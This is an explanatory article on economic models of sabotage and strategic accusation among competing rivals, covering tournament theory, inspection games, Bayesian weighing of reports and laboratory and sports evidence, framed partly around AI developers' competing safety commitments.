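# Economic models of sabotage and strategic accusation among competing rivals

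## Contests, sabotage and accusation

In economics, a contest (or tournament) is a competition in which rewards depend on how the competitors perform relative to one another. A contestant can get ahead by performing better or by sabotage, which means making a rival perform worse. Since the 1980s, economists have studied when people choose sabotage, how much damage it does and what contest organisers can do about it. A smaller body of work, much of it about doping in sport, looks at contestants who harm a rival by telling an authority that the rival has broken the rules. The accusation may be a lie, a guess or the truth, and the authority usually has to pay to find out which.

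The question arises for AI developers because they are making safety commitments while racing one another. ABC News reported in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) that Anthropic had committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access and that OpenAI would follow. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A developer that keeps a demanding commitment may fall behind one that quietly breaks it, which gives every developer a reason to watch its rivals and to accuse them.

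### Why a rival's loss is one's own gain

Lazear and Rosen (1981), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, applied the idea of a contest to pay inside firms. In their model, an employer fixes two prizes in advance, and the worker who produces more, by any margin, receives the larger one. They give the example of a corporate vice-president whose salary may triple on the day of promotion to president, even though a person's skills do not triple in a day. The salary makes more sense as a prize for which all the vice-presidents have been working. The larger the difference between the winner's and loser's prizes, called the prize gap, the more a competitor will do to win.

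Relative reward also changes what a colleague's bad luck is worth. A salesman on commission earns the same whatever the person at the next desk sells. Put the two of them up for a single promotion and this stops being true. Chowdhury and Gürtler (2015), in *Sabotage in Contests*, a survey of the economic literature, start from the fact that the competitors' chances of winning always add up to one. Suppose that two evenly matched people compete for a promotion worth $40,000. If one of them can push the other's chance down from 50% to 40%, their own rises to 60%, and that is worth $4,000 on average without any improvement in their work. (With more competitors, the saboteur has to share the victim's lost chances with everybody else in the race.)

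The prize goes to whoever wins, but the time and money that competitors spend on effort and sabotage are lost regardless, so together they can easily end up worse off than if none of them had tried.

### Sabotage, cheating and punishment

The labour economist Edward Lazear defined sabotage as "any (costly) actions that one worker takes that adversely affect the output of ..." in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (1989), a paper on why smaller pay differences can make colleagues less hostile. Such actions may be costly because they take effort, have to be hidden or risk a penalty. "Output" is too narrow a word to cover accusations. When a rival reports a runner for doping, the report doesn't change how fast the runner ran, but it changes the runner's chance of keeping the medal. Chowdhury and Gürtler's definition, a deliberate and costly act that damages a rival's likelihood of winning,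 covers this case and is more useful here. It also covers the salesmen whom John H. Patterson's National Cash Register Company employed in the 1890s to follow rival firms' salesmen from shop to shop and talk customers into cancelling their orders.

Cheating differs from sabotage because the cheat breaks the rules to raise their own performance. A cyclist who takes a banned drug is cheating, while one who loosens a rival's wheel is committing sabotage. The two can overlap. Chowdhury and Gürtler mention the claim that the boxer Sonny Liston fought Muhammad Ali with a banned substance on his gloves that irritated Ali's eyes, which would have been both. Sabotage need not break any rule, as the example of Patterson's salesmen suggests. "Violation" is a useful broader term for what competitors accuse each other of. It means a breach of any rule or commitment that binds all the competitors, such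 as doping or skipping a safety test they all agreed to run.

Punishment resembles sabotage because both do deliberate harm, but people usually punish because someone has broken a norm or behaved unfairly, and they often expect no material benefit. Chowdhury and Gürtler add that the distinction is less clear when a powerful party can bend the norm to suit itself. They cite the Burmese junta, which "punished" Aung San Suu Kyi with house arrest when her party was winning an election. Accusations are hard to classify as punishment or sabotage even when the norm is clear, because a competitor who reports a rival out of indignation may send the same letter as one who wants the rival's contract.

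### Why an accusation is an unusual kind of sabotage

A report, or accusation, is a message in which one competitor tells an inspector that another has committed a violation. For example, a runner who finishes second might report the winner for doping in the hope of inheriting the gold medal. The runner acts deliberately, gives up something by reporting (at the very least some goodwill among other athletes), and aims to take the prize away from a rival. This is sabotage under Chowdhury and Gürtler's definition even if the accusation is true, because the definition depends on harm and material motive.

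One of their own examples comes close to this. The soup maker Progresso ran advertisements pointing out that its rival Campbell's sold 95 soups containing monosodium glutamate, and Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4 to 5%. The advertisements could cause that drop without making any false statements.

Most sabotage is purely destructive, so a contest organiser loses nothing by forbidding it. Forbidding accusations, however, would also block accurate ones, which give the organiser information that it wants and may have no other way to get. The organiser cannot disregard everyone who stands to gain from accusing, because that includes nearly everyone in a position to accuse.

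A selfish motive shows that the accuser would like to see the rival in trouble, guilty or not. Whether the accuser acts on that wish only when the rival is guilty depends on what happens after the accusation. If a rival suffers only when a check confirms the violation, and the accuser faces a penalty when the check clears the rival, a selfish competitor will accuse only rivals it believes are guilty, so its accusations are useful evidence. If the accusation itself does the harm, by holding up a contract or scaring off a customer, and an accuser who is wrong faces no penalty, the same competitor will accuse whenever it is convenient, and its accusations provide very little evidence of guilt.

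A false report here means any accusation against a competitor who committed no violation. This includes honest but wrong guesses as well as lies, because the accused is innocent in both cases.

### Two firms and one contract

The inspector is the party that receives reports and can check them at a cost. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) describes an authority that verifies whether someone keeps to the rules, but usually has the resources to check only part of what there is to verify. The problem is harder in *On Cheating and Whistleblowing* (Berentsen, Brügger and Lörtscher, 2004), where a "controller" asks the loser of a competition whether the winner was doped, because the controller sees who won but not what either athlete did to win.

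In a simple invented example, two firms, Alder and Birch, compete for one city contract, which brings the winner a profit of $1 million and the loser nothing. The rules require both to safety-test their products before bidding. A firm that skips the test can spend the time and money on a stronger bid, which raises its chance of winning by ten percentage points whatever the other firm does. If both test or both skip, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one skips, its chance is 60%. Skipping therefore raises a firm's expected profit by a tenth of $1 million, or $100,000.

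If nobody checks, both firms skip testing. This is a Nash equilibrium. *Game Theory*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the term roughly as a situation in which no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep to theirs. Here, a firm that went back to testing alone would give up $100,000. An equilibrium can still be a bad outcome. Alder and Birch each win half the time, as they would if both had tested, but the city gets an untested product.

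The example now adds a city inspector. Checking a firm costs $10,000 and always reveals whether the firm ran the test. The city values each violation it catches at $100,000, and a firm that fails a check pays a $500,000 fine. To keep the calculations simple, the winning firm keeps the contract whatever a check finds.

No combination of fixed choices is stable any longer. If the inspector checks every firm, every firm will test, and the inspector spends $10,000 per check and finds nothing. If the inspector then stops checking, the firms go back to skipping the tests. Avenhaus describes the same cycle for ticket inspectors on Munich's public transport. If they check every passenger, everyone pays and there are no fines to collect, but if they check hardly anyone, many people ride without paying.

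The way out is a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each available choice instead of settling on one of them. (A single fixed choice is a pure strategy.) For the outcome to be stable, each side's probabilities must leave the other side with nothing to gain by leaning one way or the other:

- A firm is indifferent between testing and skipping when the expected fine equals the gain. If the inspector checks with probability *p*, that means $500,000 × *p* = $100,000, so *p* = 0.2.
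- The inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when the expected catch equals the cost. If firms skip with probability *q*, that means $100,000 × *q* = $10,000, so *q* = 0.1.

In equilibrium, the inspector checks one firm in five, and one firm in ten skips the test. Each side's rate depends on the other side's payoffs. Doubling the fine to $1 million therefore halves the rate of checks but leaves the rate of violations at one in ten, because the inspector's costs and benefits have not changed.

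### What a report is worth

Suppose that Birch now writes to the inspector that Alder skipped the test. Before the letter came, the inspector had reason to think this 10% likely. Bayes' rule, the theorem of probability for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, gives the size of the revision. In terms of odds it reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before considering the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* explains that the likelihood ratio measures how much more likely the evidence is if one hypothesis is true than if the alternative is. For an accusation, it is the probability of a report if there was a violation, divided by the probability of a report if there was none.

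Suppose firms in Birch's position accuse 60% of the rivals who skipped the test and 20% of those who ran it, so the likelihood ratio is 3. The prior odds of a violation were 1 to 9, so the posterior odds are 3 to 9, and the probability that an accused rival skipped the test is 25%. Counting cases gives the same result: among 100 firms, the 10 violators receive 6 reports and the 90 honest firms receive 18, so 6 of the 24 reports are correct.

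The inspector should welcome accusations in this example even though three out of four are false. Birch's letter is informative because it is more likely when a violation has occurred than when none has, so it ought to raise the inspector's suspicion. It also makes a check clearly worthwhile, since the check costs $10,000 and has a 25% chance of a catch worth $100,000.

Birch's motive affects this calculation only through the two percentages, 60 and 20. A real inspector seldom knows those percentages and has to work them out from what competitors stand to gain or lose by accusing. The 10% may also change, because firms that expect their rivals to report them may behave differently. A full model therefore has to solve for the violations, the reports and the checks together.

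### Truthful reports, false reports and silence

Competitors who can report each other may do so truthfully, do so falsely or stay silent. A theory of accusation has to explain all three outcomes, and an inspector who mistakes one for another will make serious errors.

If reports are mostly truthful, they help the inspector choose which firms to inspect. If rivals accuse 60% of violators, as before, but only 2% of honest firms, an accused firm has about a 77% probability of being guilty. For a firm that is not accused, the probability falls from 10% to about 4%.

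If rivals accuse 60% of firms regardless of what those firms have done, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the inspector learns nothing from an accusation. Checking the accused is then no better than choosing firms at random, and it may be worse, because any competitor can put a rival through an investigation just by writing a letter.

Silence is the easiest of the three to misread. Competitors may send no reports because they know nothing, or because each keeps quiet expecting the others to do the same for it, which is collusive silence. An inspector may be unable to tell this apart from an industry in which everyone follows the rules. An inspector who assumes that competitors report what they know will treat the lack of reports as evidence of compliance and put the chance of a violation at 4%, when it is still 10% or more.

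The rules alone may not determine the outcome. Many games have several equilibria, and which one the players reach depends on what they expect of one another. Two industries with identical reporting rules could in principle end up with honest reporting in one and silence in the other. The remedies can also work against each other. A penalty for refuted reports discourages groundless accusations, but it also discourages reports from competitors who are fairly sure of a violation and cannot prove it.

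## Working out what a competitor gains by harming a rival

A firm such as Birch is more likely to accuse an innocent competitor when it stands to gain a lot from the competitor's trouble. Economists have studied the temptation to harm a rival mostly in workplaces, where one employee can win a promotion by spoiling another's work. Their models leave out accusations, but in both cases the gain depends on how much a rival's setback raises one's own chance of winning and what that increase is worth.

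### Lazear's model of effort and sabotage

In Lazear's model, two workers (say Ana and Ben) want the same promotion. Each decides how hard to work and how much to sabotage the other. What the employer sees is each worker's output:

output = own effort − the rival's sabotage + luck

Luck covers everything neither of them controls, such as an easy client or a machine that breaks down. The worker with the higher output gets the promotion. A unit of effort puts Ana one unit further ahead of Ben, and so does a unit of sabotage, because it lowers Ben's output by one unit.

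Being one unit further ahead matters only if the two would otherwise have finished almost level. Suppose the difference in their luck can be anything from 10 units in Ana's favour to 10 units in Ben's, with every value equally likely. If they behave alike, one extra unit raises Ana's chance of winning by 1/20, or five percentage points, which is the probability density of the luck difference at a tie. If the promotion is worth $40,000, the extra unit is worth $2,000 to her.

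Ana will therefore work harder until the next unit of effort would cost her $2,000 in tiredness and lost evenings. She'll also go on sabotaging Ben until the next unit of damage would cost her $2,000 in time and the risk of discovery. Economists call the cost of one more unit the marginal cost, so her two decisions come down to this:

marginal cost of effort = prize gap × density of luck at a tie

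marginal cost of sabotage = prize gap × density of luck at a tie

Ben makes the same calculation. If the two have the same costs, their sabotage cancels out, each still wins half the time, and the employer loses the output they destroyed.

The right-hand sides of the two equations are identical, so the employer cannot encourage effort by widening the prize gap without also encouraging sabotage. Raising the gap to $80,000 makes each unit of lead worth $4,000 and increases both. More luck reduces both. If the difference in luck could be as large as 20 units either way, a unit of lead would be worth only $1,000, and both workers would choose less effort and less sabotage.

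This is the basis of Lazear's case for smaller pay differences. A smaller prize gap reduces workers' effort but also reduces the harm they do to each other, so some compression of pay is efficient. This argument is firmer than personnel managers' frequent claim that equal pay is good for harmony, which Lazear found far from obvious because the better workers may resent it.

### How small the prize gap should be

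The right amount of compression depends on how easy sabotage is. Suppose, for example, that effort *m* costs a worker *m*²/2 and sabotage *s* costs *c* × *s*²/2, with everything measured in units of output. A higher *c* means sabotage is harder or riskier compared with honest work. The marginal cost of effort is then *m*, and that of sabotage is *cs*.

Let *b*, the strength of the incentive, stand for the prize gap times the density of luck at a tie. Lazear's two equations become *m* = *b* and *cs* = *b*, so each worker supplies effort *b* and sabotage *b*/*c*. On average, the employer has to pay enough to cover the workers' costs, or they will leave. Per worker, this leaves a surplus of

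*b* − *b*/*c* − *b*²/2 − *b*²/(2*c*)

The first two terms are the output that survives sabotage, and the last two are the costs of effort and sabotage. An extra bit of incentive adds to the surplus as long as 1 − 1/*c* is greater than *b*(1 + 1/*c*), so the best incentive strength is

*b* = (*c* − 1)/(*c* + 1)

| Cost of sabotage, *c* | Best incentive, *b* | Sabotage per worker | Surplus at the best *b* | Surplus if *b* = 1 |
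|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage impossible | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.225 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0.083 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The last column gives the result for an employer who ignores sabotage and sets the incentive that would be best without it. At *c* = 2, this employer loses money on every worker. When sabotage is as easy as work or easier, the best prize gap is zero, which means holding no contest. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a similar proposal by Drago and Turnbull to replace the tournament with another way of motivating people where sabotage is a serious threat.

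The exact figures depend on how the cost of sabotage rises with its amount. In this illustration, the first small amount of sabotage costs almost nothing, so any prize gap produces some. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, found that evenly matched contestants can reach the outcome that would be best without sabotage if sabotage is ineffective or costly enough. Otherwise, the best pay gap shrinks as sabotage becomes more effective and grows as it becomes more expensive, much as in the table.

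Theorists have also built models in which effort and sabotage don't rise together. In one version of a model by the economist Kong-Pin Chen, sabotage doesn't depend on the prize gap, though Chowdhury and Gürtler note that this requires very restrictive assumptions. *Sabotage in Contests: An Overview* (Amegashie, 2013) describes a two-stage contest from Amegashie's earlier work. Up to a certain prize, contestants only work, and a larger prize makes them work harder. Beyond that point, effort stays flat and a larger prize only increases sabotage. An organiser who has seen bigger prizes improve performance in contests with small prizes could therefore be badly wrong about their effect when prizes are already large.

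### Sharing the gain with other competitors

If a third person joined Ana and Ben's contest, that person would gain part of any winning chance Ben lost, without doing anything. *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000) calls sabotage among lobbyists a "small number" phenomenon for this reason.

If the prize gap is again $40,000 and an act of sabotage lowers one contestant's chance by five percentage points, the saboteur gains $2,000 in a contest of two. The gain falls to $1,000 in a contest of three evenly matched people and to $200 in a contest of eleven, where ten people share the benefit. The benefit of effort is not diluted this way, because someone who works harder moves ahead of all their rivals at once. Contestants should therefore shift from sabotage towards work as the field grows. In Amegashie's numerical simulations, sabotage disappears in large contests.

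In economic terms, harming one competitor is a public good for all the others. They benefit whether or not they helped, so each would rather leave it to somebody else. Even so, Konrad also found that the possibility of sabotage can increase the total that lobbyists spend in a contest, which uses up more of the prize's value.

The number of entrants can be a poor guide to the incentive for sabotage. If the runner-up is sure that the leader will beat everyone else, the runner-up has to overcome only the leader and has as much reason for sabotage as in a contest of two. There may therefore be a lot of sabotage in a field of twenty with only two real contenders. Some acts, such as spoiling a resource that all rivals need, set back every rival at once. The saboteur then shares the gain with nobody, so a larger field does not discourage sabotage.

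### Why rivals go after the strongest

With three or more contestants, a saboteur has to choose a victim. Münster (2006), in *Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation*, analyzed this choice for contestants who know each other's abilities well. Setting back one rival helps only if the saboteur also beats everyone else. If Ana sets back her weakest rival, the strongest will often win anyway, whereas setting back the strongest may remove the last obstacle to her winning. The same damage therefore increases her chance of winning by more when she inflicts it on a stronger rival.

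When every competitor reasons this way, the contest can end up surprisingly even. The table below illustrates this using Münster's formulas. A and B are equally able, while C finds both work and sabotage twice as costly.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 12 | 12 | 6 |
| Sabotage carried out | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Sabotage suffered | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Output before luck | 5 | 5 | 5 |

C does half as much work as the others and still wins a third of the time. If A had a better chance of winning than C, B could shift some sabotage from C to A at no extra cost, and would keep doing so until A and C had equal chances. The chances stay equal only until C's costs exceed two and a half times those of A and B. Beyond that, A and B don't sabotage C at all, but C still falls behind.

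In this example, A and B each bear twice C's total costs for the same one-in-three chance. Talented people who foresee this may stay out, so that the winner comes from the less able. An employer could keep them in with a fixed payment for taking part, but would then overpay people like C. Münster's result depends on how steeply the cost of effort rises. If it rises steeply enough, more able contestants don't work much harder than the others, and their ability saves them enough to make entering worthwhile.

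Münster also considered "easy victims", contestants whom the same amount of sabotage damages more, such as a new employee who depends on colleagues for basic information. They suffer more sabotage and win less often. Münster connects the findings on able contestants and easy victims with psychological research on workplace bullying, in which some studies describe the victims as overachievers and others as vulnerable.

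### When the strongest are not the main target

Chen (2003), in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments*, likewise found that abler people face more attacks, but Münster points out that the two models treat multiple attacks on the same person differently. Münster assumes that the damage from each attack doesn't depend on how many others there are. In Chen's model, each further attack does less damage, and the person with the highest expected output doesn't always suffer the most. Who suffers most depends on how good each person is at the job relative to how good they are at sabotage.

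With only two contestants, the argument about choosing a victim does not apply. Suppose Ana is more able than Ben but sabotage costs them the same. In Lazear's equations, an extra unit of lead is worth as much to Ben as to Ana, so they sabotage each other equally. If large differences in luck are rarer than small ones, both sabotage less when the gap in ability is wide, because a unit of damage is then unlikely to change the result.

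Liu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a two-player model in which sabotage scales a rival's performance down instead of subtracting from it. The more able player doesn't necessarily suffer more attacks, and sabotage can be heavier when the two are close in ability. Chowdhury and Gürtler describe a two-player model by Deutscher and co-authors with the opposite result about ability. The abler player gains more from work, and a player who works less sabotages more, so the weaker player turns to sabotage.

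These disagreements make it unwise to assume that the better of two competitors must be the victim. The case for expecting attacks on the front-runner is much stronger when three or more competitors are vying for one prize and can choose their targets.

The target can also change when teams compete. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite Gürtler's finding that a team may do best to direct all its sabotage at the opposing team's weakest member. This happens when the members depend on each other's work and extra effort by the weakest member adds the most to the result.

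The saboteur may even be on the victim's own side. In *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize*, Baik and Lee (2025) studied two groups competing for something that some of their own members don't want. Their example is a region bidding for an airport, where some residents expect jobs and others expect noise. Depending on how strongly people feel, either the keenest supporter in each group does all the work of helping it win, or the member who would lose most from a victory does all the work of sabotaging it.

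### Contests with several rounds

In most races, competitors can see who is ahead before the race ends. *Sabotage in dynamic tournaments* (Gürtler and Münster, 2010) models a race with three players and two rounds. In each round, a player can take one step forward for free and, at a small cost, push one rival back a step. The player in front at the end wins, and a random draw settles any tie.

The table gives the chances of winning for several positions at the start of the final round. Some of these positions have more than one equilibrium, and the figures are for the equilibria Gürtler and Münster focus on.

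| Position before the final round | Chance of each leader | Chance of each player behind |
|---|---|---|
| All three level | 1/3 | – |
| Two leaders, one player a step behind | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| One leader, two players a step behind | 0 | 1/2 |
| One leader, two players two steps behind | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| One leader, two players three or more steps behind | 1 | 0 |

A leader who is one step ahead of two tied rivals is in the worst position, because both rivals push the leader back and the leader finishes last. A leader who is three steps ahead is safe, because two pushes can't close the gap and neither rival will spend resources on a push that doesn't change the ranking.

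Players who expect rivals to attack whoever is ahead have a reason not to get slightly ahead. If all three start level, the model has an equilibrium in which nobody takes a step in the first round, even though steps are free. It also has an equilibrium in which everyone works from the start, so the threat of sabotage doesn't necessarily discourage early effort. Gürtler and Münster consider this second equilibrium less plausible because it requires players not to make the obvious move of attacking the leader.

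Early attacks can also target the player who is behind. If two players begin one step ahead of the third, the third would have the best chance in the table if the positions stayed the same until the final round, so the front-runners may spend the first round trying to knock that player out. On average, the underdog loses more than one step, while each front-runner loses less than half a step. In knockout competitions, players may also look ahead to their next opponent. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a model in which the strongest semi-finalist tries to help the weaker player in the other semi-final.

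Klunover (2023), in *Punishment for sabotage in dynamic tournaments*, added an organiser to the same two-round race. The organiser can punish only one saboteur, in only one round, and does better to wait until the final round. This holds even if the organiser could punish more than one player in the first round. On this reasoning, a manager with little authority should overlook sabotage among junior staff and punish it among people close to promotion.

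### Lowering the gain

A contest organiser can reduce the prize gap, but in Lazear's model this always lowers effort somewhat. The organiser can also make sabotage less valuable without shrinking the prize, for example by bringing in competitors whom the insiders can't reach. If a firm is willing to recruit from outside, an employee who sabotages a colleague may only help an outsider win, whereas good work improves the employee's chances against both.

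Keeping competitors apart also makes sabotage harder. Before the break-up of the American telephone company AT&T, its president usually came from one of the subsidiaries. Amegashie cites Lazear as saying that competition among people at head office seemed to produce more sabotage than competition among people in different subsidiaries. Münster adds that people who don't work together are less likely to know who their strongest rival is. An organiser who keeps interim results secret also makes the strongest rival harder to identify, which gives contestants less reason to hold back early on.

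The number of prizes affects which rivals contestants sabotage. Huang, Hsueh and Zhao (2024), in *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage*, compared contests with one prize to contests with several. A single prize can direct sabotage at the favourite, while several prizes can redirect it towards weaker opponents. If everyone except the last-placed contestant does well, for example, a contestant's safest course is to make sure that someone else comes last. This gives the ablest contestant a better chance of winning, but in a market it would make it harder for a small firm to stay in business.

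The time at which the organiser sets the rewards can matter as much as their size. *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2008) models a two-person project whose owner can base pay only on whether the whole project succeeds. If the owner sets the pay in advance, each member helps the other as much as possible, but if the owner waits to see how productive each member has become, each sabotages the other as much as possible to get the better terms. A promise of equal pay removes the motive for sabotage, even if the owner hasn't yet decided on the amount.

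*Target Setting in Contests with Sabotage* (Chung, 2024) uses a more unusual design, in which two contestants choose the prize they would receive for winning, but a larger prize makes their own productive effort costlier. In equilibrium, neither sabotages the other.

Chowdhury and Gürtler cite a model by Curry and Mongrain in which an organiser takes the prize from a cheat and gives it to another contestant. This discourages cheating because an honest contestant may inherit a prize, and cheating puts that chance at risk. But if contestants can report one another, the rule also lets a runner-up gain the whole prize by getting the winner disqualified.

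### Predictions about accusations

To apply these models to accusations, suppose that a letter to the inspector costs Birch $20,000 in staff time and goodwill. The resulting investigation distracts Alder and lowers its chance of winning the $1 million contract by ten percentage points, even if Alder is innocent. With two bidders, Birch's expected gain is $100,000, so it will write the letter. With six evenly matched bidders, five firms share Alder's lost chances, and Birch's expected gain of $20,000 only just covers the cost. With seven, the letter costs more than Birch expects to gain. The same is true with two bidders if the contract is worth less than $200,000.

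An inspector should therefore expect groundless accusations to be most common when two or three serious contenders are competing for something valuable. When there are many competitors, the risk is instead that nobody reports anything. A true report by one firm also helps the violator's other rivals, so each firm that knows of a violation may wait for another to go to the expense of reporting it. All the firms can end up staying silent without having agreed to.

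With three or more competitors and a single prize, accusations should fall mostly on the strongest, and many should come from the next strongest. The leader will then receive more complaints than anyone else even if it breaks the rules no more often, so a large number of complaints against it is weaker evidence than it looks. The prize is less likely to be the motive for a complaint about a firm with little chance of winning, so that complaint may deserve more attention. The exceptions are contests with several prizes and early rounds in which the front-runners want to get rid of an underdog. With only two competitors, the closeness of the race is a better guide to the temptation to accuse than which of them is ahead.

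The model of Gürtler and Münster suggests that accusations will cluster shortly before a decision, against a leader whom the others can still catch. Competitors who expect this may hide their progress. The model also predicts that a runaway leader is safe, but this prediction applies less well to accusations. Each act of sabotage in the model moves a player back one step, and an accusation that only causes delay has much the same effect. Disqualification can remove a leader at any distance, so where it is a possible penalty, competitors may accuse a leader who is too far ahead for other forms of sabotage to work.

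Baik and Lee's result points to a different kind of informant, a member of the accused organisation who would be worse off if it succeeded. That person might report the organisation even when no competitor finds it worthwhile, and colleagues with the same objection would probably leave the reporting to that person.

In all these models, harming a rival is equally useful whether or not the rival deserves it. Real accusations can do more damage when they are true. Suppose that there are two bidders, that Birch knows whether Alder skipped the safety test, and that an investigation lowers Alder's chance of winning by 30 percentage points if it is guilty and ten if it is innocent. If each letter to the inspector costs Birch $20,000, a true accusation is profitable when the contract is worth more than about $67,000, and a false one when it is worth more than $200,000. Birch stays silent below $67,000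 and accuses Alder above $200,000, whatever it knows, so the inspector learns nothing from a letter about a contract worth more than $200,000. An accusation reveals that Alder is guilty only when the contract's value is between these figures. Reducing the prize can therefore make reports more reliable, if it falls from above $200,000 into this range, or end them, if it falls below $67,000.

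## Testing the sabotage models in laboratories and sport

Sabotage is hard to study because saboteurs hide it. Chowdhury and Gürtler found almost no field studies outside sport. They describe Microsoft's review system, in which managers ranked employees against each other and some employees withheld information to keep colleagues from getting ahead. Stories like this don't show how common sabotage is or what makes it worse. So economists have run competitions in laboratories, where they can record what contestants do to each other, and have looked for real competitions with good records.

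The studies most relevant to accusations are those in which competitors judge each other's work. A contestant who gives a rival an undeservedly low mark acts much like a firm that sends an inspector a false report, because both mislead the person who decides the outcome. Several of these studies also have an outside benchmark, such as a judgement of the same work by someone with nothing to gain, so researchers can measure the bias.

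### Judging a rival's work

In Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm's *Tournaments and Office Politics* (2010), groups of eight students spent 30 minutes preparing letters and stuffing them into envelopes they had addressed by hand. Each student then counted everyone else's envelopes and rated the quality of one envelope from each person on a scale from 0 to 1. An experimenter did the same. Afterwards, a postal worker with no stake in the results counted the envelopes and judged whether the post office could deliver them.

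The students earned $1 per envelope, adjusted for quality. In some sessions, the most productive student also won a $25 bonus. Sometimes only the experimenter's assessment determined the winner. In other sessions the seven other students' assessments counted too, so a student could improve their chance of winning by marking the others down. The table gives the results from the 2007 version of the paper, which covers 160 students.

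| | No bonus | Bonus, peers' marks don't count | Bonus, peers' marks count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Envelopes per student, adjusted for quality by the postal worker | 11.1 | 12.3 | 9.6 |
| Peers' assessment compared with the postal worker's | Slightly higher | About 1 envelope lower | About 2 envelopes lower |
| Share of peers' counts that were correct | Almost 80% | Under 60% | Under 50% |

When marks affected the bonus, students understated their rivals' output by about a fifth. They also marked rivals down when doing so could not help them. That result is statistically weak, but Carpenter and colleagues estimate from it that nearly half of the bias was an emotional response to competition and the rest was strategy. If so, some biased accusers may sincerely believe what they say.

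Balietti, Goldstone and Helbing (2016), in *Peer review and competition in the art exhibition game*, found a similar bias among people making pictures. Their 144 participants drew images on a computer and submitted them to one of several exhibitions. Each participant scored three other people's images from 0 to 10 without knowing who drew them, and high-scoring images were displayed and earned money. In one version of the game, every displayed image earned a fixed amount. In the competitive version, the successful artists split the reward, so each earned more if fewer others succeeded.

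Balietti wrote in The Conversation's *Here's how competition makes peer review more unfair* that a considerable number of reviewers in the competitive version of the experiment deliberately marked down images submitted to the same exhibition as their own. When rewards were fixed and the number of winners was unlimited, reviewers scored direct competitors about the same as everyone else, according to *Manipulation and peer mechanisms* (Olckers and Walsh, 2024), a survey of contests in which the competitors help choose the winner. As a benchmark, 620 people recruited online rated the images independently. By their ratings, competition caused reviewers to reject more good work and did not improve the displayed work on average.

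By far the largest study concerns Threadless, a company that holds weekly T-shirt design contests and lets designers rate each other's entries anonymously, from zero to five stars. *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities* (Riedl, Grad and Lettl, 2024) analyzes 38 million ratings by about 75,000 designers in 511 contests between 2001 and 2011. Designers often rated entries in weeks when they had not entered, so the paper uses those ratings as a benchmark for the ratings the same designers gave while competing. It also compares competitors' ratings of a design with other people's ratings of the same design. These comparisons separate sabotage from low ratings due to harsh critics or bad designs.

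On average, entering a contest made a designer 0.8 percentage points less likely to give somebody else's design zero stars. Three quarters of designers rated their own entries, and 97% of those ratings were five stars, while the average rating for other people's work was 1.8. This self-voting was at least partly strategic. When Threadless began to drop designs that averaged less than 1.5 stars after 100 ratings, designers started voting for themselves earlier in the week, when the vote was most likely to save their designs.

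The kindness at Threadless qualifies the results of the other experiments, because people with a reason to harm their rivals do not necessarily harm most of them. The bias appears when the results are broken down by the size of the prize and the ability of the rival.

### Larger prizes

In Lazear's model, a larger prize gap increases both effort and sabotage. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Sabotage in Tournaments* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2011), participants likewise worked harder and did more damage when the gap between the winner's and loser's wages was larger.

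Threadless provided a test with real prizes when it doubled its weekly prize from $500 to $1,000 in 2005. It announced the change on the day it took effect, so designers could not prepare. Riedl and colleagues compared the six months before and after. Entries improved, judging by the ratings of designers who weren't competing. Competitors also became 2.2 percentage points more likely to give a rival zero stars.

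Competing made designers 3.7 percentage points less likely to give zero stars before the prize increased, and 1.5 points less likely afterwards. The larger prize removed more than half of this generosity without turning the average competitor into a saboteur.

Football provided a similar test when leagues raised the reward for a win from two points to three but kept one point for a draw. This doubled the gain from turning a draw into a win. Carpenter and colleagues cite Garicano and Palacios-Huerta's finding that teams with more incentive to win put more effort into both scoring and dirty play. The two effects cancelled out, so the number of goals did not change. In a 2012 paper, Balafoutas, Lindner and Sutter similarly used a rule change in judo as a natural experiment, in which incentives change for reasons outside the athletes' control. Chowdhury and Gürtler list that paper among the field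 studies from sport that confirm that competitors sabotage each other.

Using survey data from ordinary workplaces, Drago and Garvey found that Australian employees help each other less when promotion incentives are strong. Withholding help is a mild form of sabotage that an employer would struggle to prove.

*Incentives, competition, and inequality in markets for creative production* (Balietti and Riedl, 2021) reports an experiment in which people recruited online played a version of the art game in groups of nine. Some groups had three identical exhibitions, each with two prizes of 250 tokens. Others had a top exhibition with one prize of 500 tokens, a middle one with two prizes of 250 and a bottom one with four of 125. Reviews counted as strategic if they gave a direct competitor less than 0.5 points out of 10. Among the 171 participants in groups that nobody left early, strategic reviews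 were about equally common whether the exhibitions were identical or unequal, but in the unequal groups they were concentrated in the top exhibition.

This result fits the theory fairly well, although it looks like evidence against it. Both arrangements offered 1,500 tokens per round in total, so a larger prize at the top meant smaller prizes at the bottom. If sabotage depends on the size of the prize, it should move towards the top exhibition, as it did, and the total need not rise. Someone judging an accusation should therefore look at what that particular accuser stands to win, since the average prize in the industry may be a poor guide to it.

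### Abler rivals

Studies of biased judgement give good support to the prediction that competitors attack the strongest. In the envelope experiment, students systematically undercounted another student's output only when that student had produced more than they had and their reports affected the bonus. Carpenter and colleagues estimate that if a student was four envelopes ahead of a reviewer, the reviewer's count would put the student three ahead.

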